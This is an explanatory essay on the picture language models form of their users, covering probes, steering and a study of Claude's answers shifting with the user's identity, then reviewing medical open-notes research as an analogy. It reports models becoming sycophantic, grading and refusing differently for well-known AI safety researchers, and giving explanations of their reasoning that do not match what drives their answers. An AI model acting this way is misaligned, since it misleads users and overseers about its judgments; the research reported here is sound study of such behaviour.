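# Should users be able to see and correct a language model's internal picture of them?

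## What a model's picture of its user is, and how it changes the answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fit their answers to the person asking, often by assuming things that person never said. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. The user never claimed to be French or to live in France, but the answer makes sense only if the model has assumed something of the kind. Its answers to other questions support this. When the user asks a follow-up about "the capital", the model answers Paris, and if the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead of the Eiffel Tower, the model's answers assume Japan.

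Researchers call this set of assumptions the user model. It is what a language model has inferred about the person it is talking to, in whatever form the model holds it. Each entry, such as age group, gender, education, income or intent, is called an attribute. Attributes can be wrong. The person who mentioned the Eiffel Tower may be an American planning a holiday, in which case the euro was a lucky guess and the next answer, about where to renew a passport, may be useless. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes who the user is from who the model believes the user to be. In this literature, "believes" is shorthand for what the model assumes in its answers.

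Some of these guesses are good. For the 2024 experiment *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, about 300 words from each writer's dating-site essays, after removing profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender. The model guessed gender correctly for 86% of writers, education for 79% and ethnicity for 82%. A baseline using only each group's frequency scored 50%, 56% and 60%. On sexual orientation, the model scored 67%, below the baseline's 93%.

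The idea of showing such guesses to users came partly from an exchange in Portuguese. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that in 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed Viégas as a man. When Viégas suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. The same guess would have been much harder to notice in English, which has fewer gendered forms. Viégas and a longtime collaborator, Martin Wattenberg, wondered what else a chatbot was guessing, and their lab later built a dashboard that displays a model's guesses and lets people change them.

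### Three forms of the user model

A user model can sit in three places, and someone who wants to inspect or correct it faces a different job in each.

In its simplest form, a model's picture of its user is text in the context. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including the conversation so far and any instructions and background that the product adds in a system prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the user's account e-mail address there, which can be enough for a model to work out the user's employer and sometimes their whole career. OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, asks for the user's name during set-up. An agent with access to someone's computer may also come across a name in software settings or personal files.

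Stored memory consists of written notes about a user that a product keeps between conversations and feeds back to the model. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built a simple version for a trial at Google DeepMind. At the end of each day, software summarized what a participant had discussed, and the running summary went into the chatbot's system prompt the next day. Because the notes are text, a product can show them to users and let them delete lines, as some products' memory pages do. But a model usually writes the notes, selecting and rephrasing what the user disclosed.

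The third kind, which includes the guess about the Eiffel Tower, exists only in the model's internal calculations. Another example comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, in which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. They used a second language model to translate the first one's internal numbers into words. In five transcripts, each with a different language, that language appeared in the translations well before the model wrote any of it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared. In the Russian case, the model already represented the user as a Russian speaker before it reached "vodka", the only suggestive word in the prompt, and it still answered in Russian when the researchers changed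 the drink to champagne.

The translation tool sometimes invents details, so its output alone would have been weak evidence. The team looked for a cause and found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A user would have had only the baffling reply as evidence.

### Activations, probes and steering

To understand this third kind, we need to look at how a model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and represents every token as a long list of numbers. The numbers it computes between the words going in and the words coming out are called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Each token's list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer does a round of calculation and adds its results to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual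 stream. It holds 5,120 numbers per token in LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open model that Chen, Wu and colleagues used for the Harvard dashboard in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

Information about a user's income or age is usually spread across many of the model's activations rather than held in a single number. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a weighted sum of these activations. As an invented example, suppose the activations at some point in a conversation are 2, 1 and 0, and a probe for high income has the weights 1, −1 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve, converts that sum into a 73% probability of high income. Researchers find the weights by fitting the probe to many conversations for which they already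 know the user's attribute or have set it themselves.

Steering means changing the activations while the model is answering. In the toy case, subtracting the probe's weights once turns 2, 1, 0 into 1, 2, −1. The probe's sum is now 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, which the curve converts to 12%. The model then uses the altered numbers in the rest of its computation, just as it would have used the originals. In general, steering replaces *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *x* is the activations, *v* is a direction and *N* is the strength of the push.

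A successful probe shows that information about the user is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires steering the model's picture of the user and checking whether its answers change. When Chen and colleagues asked their model about transport to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered its picture of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. Holmov and colleagues got more affordable travel tips when they changed the inferred income from middle to low, which is easier to justify than a false statement about what airlines offer. They also found that steering a model's guess about the user's intent changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the wording of the request stayed the same.

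### How much the picture changes the answers

Those experiments used small open models. Outsiders cannot read or alter the activations of the strongest commercial models, so researchers instead change the information those models get about the user and compare the answers. The research lab Transluce published a large test of this kind in August 2026. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude Code on the same tasks for 280 users. For each user, they put the person's e-mail address in the context, named the working folder after the person and added a memory file with a name and an employer or occupation.

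The users came in four groups of 70. The first was well-known people in AI, deliberately weighted toward safety researchers. The second had the same employers but ordinary names, to separate the effect of working at, say, OpenAI from the effect of being famous. The third was celebrities from outside AI, mostly actors, musicians and athletes. The fourth, the baseline, was members of the general public drawn from a synthetic dataset. Each user went through about 100 items per task, using Claude Sonnet 5, or Sonnet 4.6 for the grading.

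| Task | What the model had to do | Average shift for well-known AI people, against the general public |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own behavior | Choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then state how confident it was of really acting that way | 1.4 percentage points less confident |
| Estimating its own ability | Give its chance of solving a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test | 1.5 percentage points lower |
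| Grading | Score an assistant's reply from 1 to 10 | 0.11 points harsher |
| Borderline requests | Respond to a request that might be innocent or harmful | Similar rate of refusal, but explicit reasoning 10 percentage points more often |

These averages are small but far too consistent to be chance. The namesakes with AI employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from the employer and part from the person.

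Some individuals changed the answers much more. With Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, as the user, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range of the general public. Claude also treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. It treated the linguist Emily Bender's requests as suspicious 14 points more often and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but had eight of the ten largest effects. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment and regard it as an accident of training.

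A model's answer to a borderline request should arguably depend on who is asking, since a safety researcher may have good reason to ask a question that would look odd from someone else. There seems to be less reason for its grade of a stranger's chat reply to depend on who asked for the grade.

The pattern extends beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with four made-up people on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek models. Askell's name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models and the grades that 21 gave when asked for them directly. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 16 of the confidence drops and 13 of the grade drops remained significant, and no model moved significantly the other way. Newer models showed neither larger nor smaller shifts overall. Which people a model singles out evidently depends on the model. A repeat of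 the full roster on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, again put safety researchers in eight of the top ten places, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to ordinary users. The team first tried a wider set of tasks and scaled up only those that showed a signal. The tasks they dropped tended to have clear right answers, and Claude was already close to perfect on them. The four remaining tasks therefore show that the effect exists but give little idea of how common it is. The large shifts also occurred with famous names. Among the 70 members of the public, swapping one unknown name and job for another barely changed confidence, which had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points once Zhong and colleagues had subtracted random noise.

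Smaller cues can still affect answers to other kinds of question. In informal tests in 2026, an experimenter sent everyday requests to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. A request for a book recommendation with a smiley and exclamation marks tended to bring romances and romantic comedies, while a blunt version brought more science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions focused on safety and wellness for users who wrote in a feminine style, and on surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine. But all 40 replies about chest symptoms recommended seeking an evaluation, under names such as Emily, Greg, Jamal and Maria.

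Salary advice barely changed either, even when the model had formed a definite picture of the user. One invented user chatted about Aspen and boarding school, another about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Gemini recommended salaries of roughly $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, though it later estimated their incomes at $800,000 to $1 million and about $85,000. The experimenter guesses that later training has taught these models to keep social inferences out of answers where using them would look like discrimination, but to use them where the result passes for personal taste.

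Those tests were few, and a smiley changes the tone of a request as well as the apparent gender of its writer, so the result may not hold generally. It also conflicts with earlier work. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that answers varied with the social markers in a user's writing, even on factual questions, in every high-stakes use it examined, including medical advice, legal information, eligibility for government benefits and salary recommendations. Newer models may have improved. A name at the end of a message may also be a weaker cue than a dialect throughout it. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same models.

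### Why asking the model is not enough

An obvious remedy is for users to ask a model to describe its picture of them and explain how that picture affected its answer. Current models will usually produce an explanation, but it is only loosely connected to what they do.

Zhong and colleagues looked for the connection in the reasoning that many models now write out before answering. They had another model read these traces and flag any that identified or discussed the user. In the main runs on Claude, it flagged 118 of 14,066 traces, or 0.84%. A check by hand suggested that it missed very little, but Anthropic releases only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, so the full traces may mention the user somewhat more often. When the team switched reasoning off, the drop in confidence for well-known AI people was still 80 to 83% as large, so most of the effect did not depend on written reasoning.

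Older models' reasoning traces mentioned who the user was more often. In the 24-model comparison, 64% of GLM-4.6's traces did so, as did 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The figure was under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their answers still shifted with the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is the clear exception among recent models. In most cases, then, users can't learn a current model's picture of them by reading its reasoning.

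Telling the model a fact about someone seems to work differently from letting it recognize them. When Zhong and colleagues wrote into the memory file that an unknown user tested Claude for misaligned behavior, Claude discussed the user in up to a quarter of its responses. Its confidence fell by 3.82 points with reasoning on and by 1.70 with reasoning off, so here much of the effect did appear to come from the written reasoning. Users would most need help finding inferences that nobody stated.

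Asking the model directly has further weaknesses. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own output unreliably, giving accounts that are convincing but spurious. Models may also decline to answer, as GPT-5.6 did when the experimenter asked it to give a number for a user's income. Even a frank answer can mislead. Gemini readily named two incomes, one about ten times the other, but the difference had almost no effect on its advice. A user who saw only those figures would have suspected bias in the salary recommendation, though there was hardly any.

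For these reasons, Choi and colleagues use what they call a revealed belief, the attribute value that a model's answers imply, regardless of what the model says when asked directly. To learn whether a model takes the user to live in Japan, for example, they ask where to renew a driver's license and check whether the reply names an office in Tokyo. This method requires several well-chosen questions for each attribute, and it reveals the belief only after the model has answered. The alternative is to read the model's activations, using either probes or a decoder, a second language model trained to answer questions about those activations in words. Choi and colleagues found that their decoders often did better than asking the model directly.

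### Personalization and its costs

The user model is still worth keeping. A model should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and to a graduate student in physics, which it can hardly do without some idea of who is asking. Choi and colleagues list better advice and replies suited to a person's age and culture among the benefits. Akbulut and colleagues add education, accessibility and the chance to serve people with different values. Weaver reports that Wattenberg calls the ability to give different people opposite answers both an effective and a problematic way to tailor responses.

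The same capacity can also make answers worse, because a model that infers a user's opinions can agree with them instead of correcting them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, about 90 queries each, and had five models give personal advice with and without that history. For three of the models, a condensed memory profile of the user was associated with the largest increases in over-agreement: 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so memory does not inevitably increase sycophancy. Invented conversations unrelated to the user also made two of the models more agreeable, which suggests that some of the increase comes from the length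 of the context alone.

Jain and colleagues also had two models infer each participant's political views, then asked the participants how accurate the inferences were. GPT 4.1 Mini's were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. When a model inferred correctly, its explanations of political topics leaned further toward the user's views. Correcting a wrong inference could therefore make this problem worse, because the model could then tailor its explanations to the user's actual views. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the team also suggested letting users turn down personalization in long conversations, which is a different control from correcting the model's errors.

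Personalization may change how people relate to chatbots less than its critics fear. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. Some used a version with memory, some used one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and some used one that knew nothing about them. Participants' sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. But the chatbots were given only what participants chose to disclose, in the questionnaire or in conversation, and the trial did not isolate the effect of traits that a model infers.

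The case for disclosure is strongest for traits the user has not stated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a user model may encode protected demographic attributes, which people may want to know about or adjust. Choi and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Someone who asks for book recommendations may be glad of a guess about their taste, but few people would endorse a model hiding direct flights from them. Users can rarely apply this test at present because they do not know what the model has assumed.

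Should people see the picture a model has of them, including the parts nobody wrote down? And if an entry is wrong, can they correct it so that the model's answers change along with the label? Letting people see the picture doesn't guarantee that they can correct it, since some stereotyped inferences persist even after a user has told the model the truth.

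## What reading their notes did to patients' trust and worry

The closest tested case is in medicine. After a visit, a doctor writes down what the patient reported, what the examination showed and what the doctor thinks it means, which may include a suspicion the two never discussed. Other clinicians read the note and act on it, so it can affect which tests, drugs and referrals the patient gets. For a long time, patients hardly ever saw these notes. Americans had a right to view their records, but clinicians rarely offered to share the notes (Leveille, Walker and colleagues, 2012, *Evaluating the impact of patients' online access to doctors' visit notes*).

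Over the past fifteen years or so, many health systems have started letting patients read what clinicians wrote about them after a visit, a practice known as open notes. The doctors who objected thought that patients would be confused, anxious or offended, and that clinicians would stop writing frankly. Anyone designing a display of a user model will recognize these worries.

### The first year of OpenNotes

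The study that did most to change minds ran in 2010 and 2011 at a Boston teaching hospital, a mostly rural health system in Pennsylvania and a Seattle hospital that serves many poor and homeless patients. For about a year, patients could read their primary care doctor's notes on a secure website, and they got an e-mail when a new one was ready. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reported the results for 105 doctors and the 13,564 patients who had at least one note to read.

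The researchers let doctors volunteer rather than assigning anyone at random. Leveille and colleagues explain that many doctors would have refused to join the first wave of an experiment that might add to their work, and that randomizing only the willing ones would have left far fewer patients with access. Between 19% and 87% of doctors volunteered, depending on the site, and they could exclude individual patients without giving a reason. In Seattle, the study left out 1,023 people, most of whom had major mental illness, a substance abuse problem or both. The people most likely to react badly were therefore underrepresented.

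In Pennsylvania, 71% of the 51 surveyed doctors who had declined to take part thought that visits would take significantly longer, and 61% thought that they would write less candidly. The doctors who volunteered worried less, and for most of them even these milder fears did not come true.

| Volunteer doctors who expected the change before the study → who reported it afterward | Boston | Pennsylvania | Seattle |
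|---|---|---|---|
| Visits take significantly longer | 23% → 3% | 32% → 5% | 21% → 0% |
| More time spent writing or editing notes | 46% → 21% | 36% → 14% | 34% → 0% |
| Less candid notes | 33% → 28% | 32% → 9% | 39% → 11% |
| Different wording about mental health | 44% → 36% | 27% → 27% | 53% → 11% |
| Different wording about weight | 18% → 33% | 18% → 5% | 21% → 5% |

Patients sent no more e-mails than in the year before, and several doctors wondered whether the experiment had started. "In reality, it was not a big deal," one wrote. The Seattle column deserves little weight because each doctor there had fewer than 20 patients in the study. Invited patients made up only 31% of the doctors' lists in Boston and 21% in Pennsylvania. Doctors with a thousand or more patients were more likely to spend extra time on their notes (7 of 24, compared with 4 of 37 with smaller lists), so a full rollout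 might take more of doctors' time than these figures suggest.

Among patients with notes available, 84% in Boston, 82% in Pennsylvania and 47% in Seattle opened at least one. Of the 5,219 who did so and answered the final survey, 77% to 87%, depending on the site, felt more in control of their care. Between 1% and 8% reported confusion, worry or offense, while 26% to 36% had privacy concerns. About 99% wanted to keep their access. Around a fifth of the doctors would have preferred to stop sharing notes, but none of the Boston and Pennsylvania doctors stopped when given the choice.

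Doctors often misjudged how patients felt about reading their notes. At the Pennsylvania site, 42% of doctors believed that patients worried more after reading them, several times the share of patients who reported it. One patient whose doctor had called them "mildly obese" joined Weight Watchers and started exercising every day. Other doctors in the study replaced such phrases with "body mass index" for fear of giving offense. Delbanco and colleagues suspect that not knowing what is in the record may cause more anxiety than reading it. They also suspect that people who expect to be upset don't open their notes, which would make the practice seem less upsetting than it is.

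About three in five patients wanted to be able to add comments to a note, and about a third of doctors agreed. One in three patients wanted to approve the note's contents, which 85% to 96% of doctors opposed.

These findings describe what participants felt and said, and there was no randomized control group to show what they would have felt without access to their notes. Only 41% of the patients with notes answered the final survey. Its statements about benefits were also easy to agree with ("I take better care of myself"), which Delbanco and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the results. The comparison between doctors' forecasts and their later reports is more reliable because the same doctors answered both times.

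### Seven years on

By 2014 the three health systems had opened the notes of nearly all their outpatient clinicians, including surgeons, physical therapists and many mental health staff. For *OpenNotes After 7 Years* (2019), Walker, Leveille and colleagues surveyed the systems' patients in 2017. Of the 22,947 note readers in the analysis, 73% said reading notes was very important for taking care of their health, and 70% said it was very important for feeling in control of their care. Only 3.3% had been very confused by a note, and 4.8% were more worried after reading. Another finding was that 11% had serious concerns about privacy.

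These figures come from the 29,656 patients who replied, 21.7% of the 136,815 invited. Older people replied more often at all three sites, and white people more often at two. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had finished college. If the patients who didn't reply were three times as likely to be worried as those who did, the real share of worried patients would be about 12% instead of 5%. The real share could also be lower than 5%, because upset patients have a reason to fill in a survey. The invitations went only to people who had used the website in the past year, at a time when fewer than half of outpatients had an account. Three-quarters of the note readers had been reading notes for at least a year, so people who tried it once and were put off were less likely to be counted.

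Patients rated their confusion from 0 to 10, and Walker and colleagues counted only those who answered 8 or more among the 3.3% who were "very confused". *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes* (Childers, Marron and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 37,103 users of open notes at the US Veterans Administration. They answered a milder question, and 27.2% found information in their notes difficult to understand. The two results are compatible, because many readers struggle with parts of a note but few are badly confused by it.

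### What survives randomization

To find out whether access itself makes people feel better, researchers have to randomly choose which willing patients get it. Ross, Moore and colleagues (2004) did this at a heart-failure clinic in Denver, in *Providing a Web-based Online Medical Record with Electronic Communication Capabilities to Patients*. They recruited 107 patients who were interested in reading their records and randomly gave 54 of them access for a year, while the other 53 waited until the trial ended. Besides doctors' notes and test results, the system included a guide to heart failure and a way to message the nurses.

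Ross and colleagues mainly tested whether patients who could read their notes would feel more able to manage their illness. After a year, these patients scored 91 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the control group scored 85. The difference was smaller than the 7.7 points the researchers had set as meaningful, and chance could explain it (p = 0.08). Patients with access also reported following medical advice better, scoring 85 against the control group's 78, and this difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. They felt that their doctors understood them better and explained things better, but neither difference was significant after the same correction.

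The group with access to their records made 20 visits to the emergency department, and the control group made 8. Ross and colleagues doubt that reading the record was the cause. Only four of the 20 visits came within a week of using the system, and hospital admissions and deaths were almost identical in the two groups. The trial had half the planned number of patients and lost a quarter of them by the end, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

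Two later reviews consider the Denver results alongside those of other trials. Cochrane's *Adult patient access to electronic health records* (2021), led by Ammenwerth, covers ten randomized trials published from 2000 on. It concludes that access may make little or no difference to patients' satisfaction or sense of empowerment, which is the closest thing in these trials to the feeling of control that patients often report in surveys. Access may slightly improve how well patients keep up with monitoring their health risks. The reviewers rate the quality of all this evidence as low or very low.

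Neves, Freise and colleagues (2020) reviewed more trials, 20 in all, in *Impact of providing patients access to electronic health records*, and reached a somewhat more favorable conclusion. They pooled six trials that measured HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached, which doctors use to track diabetes. It fell by 0.32 percentage points more in patients with access. This benefit remained when the team removed the weaker trials, but a small improvement in blood pressure did not. In two trials, patients with access were also more likely to be up to date with preventive care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Two trials found higher patient satisfaction and two did not. One trial found a gain in an empowerment score, but another using the same scale did not.

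The reviews seem to disagree about blood sugar. The Cochrane team considered the trials too different to combine, and judged that access to records may have little or no effect on it. Any improvement may also have come from something other than reading, because every trial in the larger review combined access with other features. In diabetes trials, these could be substantial. One group could upload glucose readings, take half a day of training and exchange messages with a care manager, so that trial cannot isolate the effect of seeing one's record. Many of the trials also showed patients test results and medication lists rather than anything a clinician had written about them. Two entries in the table of 20 trials appear to describe the same 107 patients in Denver.

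An exception is a small trial in type 1 diabetes that gave 42 patients access to their whole record, including physicians' notes. Their confidence in managing the disease rose slightly, while that of the 36 controls fell. The patients with access could also upload glucose readings and draw up action plans, so it is hard to know what the notes contributed.

Worry is the most important outcome for anyone thinking of showing people a picture of themselves, but there is almost no trial evidence on it. None of the ten trials in the Cochrane review assessed anxiety more than anecdotally. Neves and colleagues, who searched from 1997, found one older trial that did. In 1999, Jones and colleagues reported on 525 radiotherapy patients, some of whom could see a summary of their own record on a touch-screen computer, with explanations of the medical terms. Others got only general information about cancer.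 The group with general information was more anxious, a difference that Neves and colleagues put at 18%, and depression scores did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, since people with cancer have as much to fear from their records as anyone. But the patients were reading an explained summary, and this is a single trial from before most people had the internet at home.

### Trust, and who gained most

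Patients often report that reading their notes improved their opinion of the doctor. *How the Use of a Patient-Accessible Health Record Contributes to Patient-Centered Care*, a 2021 review, includes 17 descriptive studies of the relationship between patients and clinicians. In several, patients felt more equal to their doctors or better understood their expertise, and respectful wording increased their trust. The better-designed studies found less benefit. Three studies with control groups and one before-and-after study of a single practice found no significant difference in the relationship. In two other before-and-after studies, trust rose, but by less than patients and professionals had expected.

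The Denver trial had a similar result. After a year, patients with and without access to their notes both rated their confidence in their doctors' competence at 4.5 out of 5 on average. The ratings had started at 4.5, which left little room for improvement. People who already trust their doctor may find that the notes confirm their view.

The patients whom health care tends to serve worst seem to have the most to gain from reading their notes. In the 2017 survey, 84% of Black patients rated note reading as very important for taking care of their health, compared with 72% of white patients. Among those who had not gone beyond high school, 65% considered it very important for preparing for visits, compared with 46% of those with a master's degree or doctorate. The gap was just as wide between people who usually spoke another language at home and those who spoke English. *The Importance of Visit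 Notes on Patient Portals* (2018), a study of nearly 7,000 patients, similarly found that less educated patients were nearly three times as likely as more educated ones to call reading notes extremely important for understanding and engaging in their care. Patients can reread a note slowly or with a relative, which they can't do with a hurried conversation.

These ratings measure usefulness rather than trust, and they come from people who had already reached the website. In Denver, 26% of the patients who declined to join the trial had a college degree, compared with about half of those who took part. None of the trials that Neves and colleagues reviewed tested whether access narrows or widens the gap between groups. Among patients who read their notes, disadvantaged patients may benefit most, but fewer of them get as far as reading them.

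### Patients who felt judged

Most of the distress in these studies has more to do with how clinicians describe people than with bad news. In *Patient Experiences With Full Electronic Access to Health Records and Clinical Notes* (2013), a US veteran describes walking out of an eye appointment after the optometrist refused to deal with a pair of glasses from outside the veterans' health system. Later, while looking for something else in the record, the veteran found that the optometrist had called the encounter "hostile". "I felt there was a wall there after that," the veteran told the researchers.

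Patients can also be offended by entries that nobody disputes. In *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records* (2026), patients who had received mental health care objected to finding their diagnosis in notes about unrelated complaints. One went to the doctor with a bad foot, and the record of the visit listed recurrent depression first. Another asked, "How does a psychiatric diagnosis affect wound care?" Some of the diagnoses had been irrelevant for years. These patients felt labeled and suspected that the label influenced how clinicians would treat everything else.

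Some of the trouble comes from doctors' habit of writing that a patient "denies" drinking or "complains of" pain, which sounds neutral to colleagues but accusing to the patient. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (2025) recommends "reports" or "does not report" instead, warns against labels such as "difficult patient", and suggests recording the reason for a behavior. Writing that a patient often misses insulin because there is no refrigerator at work is fairer to the patient than writing "noncompliant", and it gives a colleague more to act on.

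### Psychiatric notes

Psychiatry is the hardest case because psychiatric notes consist mostly of the clinician's picture of the person. In October 2015, Skåne, in southern Sweden, became the first Swedish region to open adult psychiatric notes online. Staff filled in a survey before the change, and *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)* (Petersson and Erlingsdóttir, 2018) reports a second survey of them a year and a half later.

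Beforehand, almost 60% of staff expected patients who read their notes to worry more, and half expected them to find the notes more confusing than helpful. Afterward, 34% thought these patients did worry more, and 25% thought the notes confused them more than they helped. These drops were much smaller than in American primary care. About 40% of staff had expected patients to feel more in control, but 24% thought they did, and only 14% believed that reading the notes made patients trust them more. Staff most often named people with personality disorders, psychosis or paranoia as those who might find open notes particularly problematic.

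Petersson and Erlingsdóttir surveyed clinicians rather than patients. Only 28% of the staff replied, and 42% of those who answered had never had a patient bring up the contents of a note. Much of what they said about patients' reactions is therefore guesswork, of the kind that the Pennsylvania doctors got wrong. *A Theoretical Twist on the Transparency of Open Notes* (2019) analyzes the staff's written comments, which still suggest how reading notes might raise or lower trust. One clinician described patients who badly need to feel understood and who lose trust when a note seems to show that they weren't. Another valued being able to show patients that the staff had no "hidden agenda".

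American mental health clinicians have been wary too. Blease, Torous and Hägglund (2020) report in *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* that nearly half of those at one veterans' medical center would have been "pleased" to see open notes end. Clinicians in general are more positive. Once open notes were established, 74% of those surveyed for *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients* (2020) considered them a good idea.

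### Whether clinicians wrote less candidly

If doctors leave their real opinions out of a note because the patient will read it, the patient sees a picture that the doctor no longer uses to make decisions. Many clinicians report writing less candidly once patients can read their notes. In Skåne, 62% of psychologists and 38% of doctors said they did so after patients gained access. About 60% of each profession had feared beforehand that they would, so the psychologists were about right and the doctors too pessimistic. Blease and colleagues cite a small Swedish survey in which two-thirds of oncologists said they wrote less candidly, and an American one in which 69% of mental health clinicians said they included less detail.

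Some of these changes are improvements. About half of the primary care doctors in a large US survey had stopped using terms like "noncompliant", and a quarter used more encouraging language. But a quarter had also changed how they recorded differential diagnoses, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. If a doctor leaves cancer off that list to avoid frightening the patient, the next doctor doesn't get the warning either. In the OpenNotes study, a few doctors left out alternative diagnoses to consider at the next visit, or personal reminders about sensitive issues.

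Researchers who compared the notes themselves found less change. One team used software to count emotional and reasoning words in cancer specialists' notes and found no significant difference after patients got access. Another compared short word sequences in more than 100,000 notes by 36 cancer and blood specialists and found no change on average. Blease and colleagues are rightly cautious about both results. Counting words cannot reveal a diagnosis that a doctor considered but left out, and an average can hide a few doctors who changed a great deal. But doctors may also overestimate how much they have altered their style. Probably, most notes changed little, while some clinicians trimmed the sensitive passages.

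In Norway, some health workers have kept what Blease and colleagues call a "shadow record" of information they think the patient should not see. Their patients can see a record, but not everything that clinicians use.

### From pilot to default

American law gave patients access to their notes before researchers had settled how reading them affects patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the federal rule that followed it required health providers to make eight types of notes available to patients online, promptly and without charge, by April 5, 2021. Childers and colleagues list the eight types as consultation notes, histories and physical examinations, discharge summaries, procedure notes, progress notes, and the written reports on imaging, laboratory tests and pathology. Some hospital ethics services still keep their notes behind internal firewalls, and it is unclear whether the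 law allows this.

By 2020, more than ten countries had introduced some form of open notes, including Estonia, Norway and Sweden. In Sweden, about 1.8 million of 10 million citizens had read their notes online by April 2018. *Anticipated Benefits and Concerns of Sharing Hospital Outpatient Visit Notes With Patients* (2021) describes Dutch patients' right to electronic access to their records, but treats sharing doctors' free-text notes as more controversial than sharing laboratory values.

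Unlike the volunteers of 2010, patients under the American rule have doctors who did not choose to take part, and they may receive a pathology report before anyone has called to explain it. The older surveys provide little evidence about either difference. Newer research has looked closely at wording and offense, but evidence on the broader effects has been slow to appear. *Empowering patients through clinical notes access* (Yoshimura, Greenfield and colleagues, October 2025) still cites a 2020 systematic review first to support the claim that access makes patients more engaged.

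### A doctor's note and a user model

Much of what patients liked about their notes is something a user model doesn't offer. Patients used their notes to remember a treatment plan or prepare for the next visit, which required information that only the doctor had. A user who opens a panel and finds "aged 30 to 40, university degree, middle income" learns nothing new about themselves, only how the model has classified them. That is valuable if the classification is wrong or if they would rather the model did not use it. The large majorities of patients who felt more in control of their care are therefore a poor guide to how people would feel about seeing a list of attributes.

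The doctors' mistaken forecasts are more relevant. In primary care, doctors expected far more distress than patients reported. A developer who assumes that users would find their user model too disturbing to see may be making the same mistake. The developer could find out by showing a random half of users their model and asking both halves about worry and trust, which is much easier for a chatbot company than for a hospital. Medical researchers relied on satisfaction surveys for years and learned very little about anxiety from their trials.

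Patients' complaints about labeling probably also apply to a language model's picture of its users. The patient with the bad foot objected only to the depression diagnosis appearing in that note, not to the diagnosis itself. Someone who asked for a recipe could be similarly irritated to see a guess about their income beside it, even if the guess were correct.

A note also has an author, who signed it and whom the patient may well meet again. When a man in the Denver trial disagreed with a statement about his drinking, he could ask for an amendment, and the clinic documented his concerns. The veteran knew whom to blame for the word "hostile". Nobody wrote the entry for low income in a user model. The company that trained the model is responsible for the entry in a general way, but no employee formed that opinion of the user or could explain it. Some of the trust that patients describe was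 trust in a person who turned out to have nothing to hide, and it is not obvious what users would trust instead when there is no such person.

Patients who read their notes see the same text that other clinicians act on. Likewise, when a user model is stored as text in the context or in memory, users can read the same text the model uses. When it exists only in activations, someone has to build a probe or decoder to put it into words, and users see that tool's output. If the display wrongly reads "low income", the user can't tell whether the error is in the model's picture of them or in the tool's reading of it. A product could also show users a page of stored memories while the model's responses depend on other guesses in its activations. This would resemble the Norwegian shadow record, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

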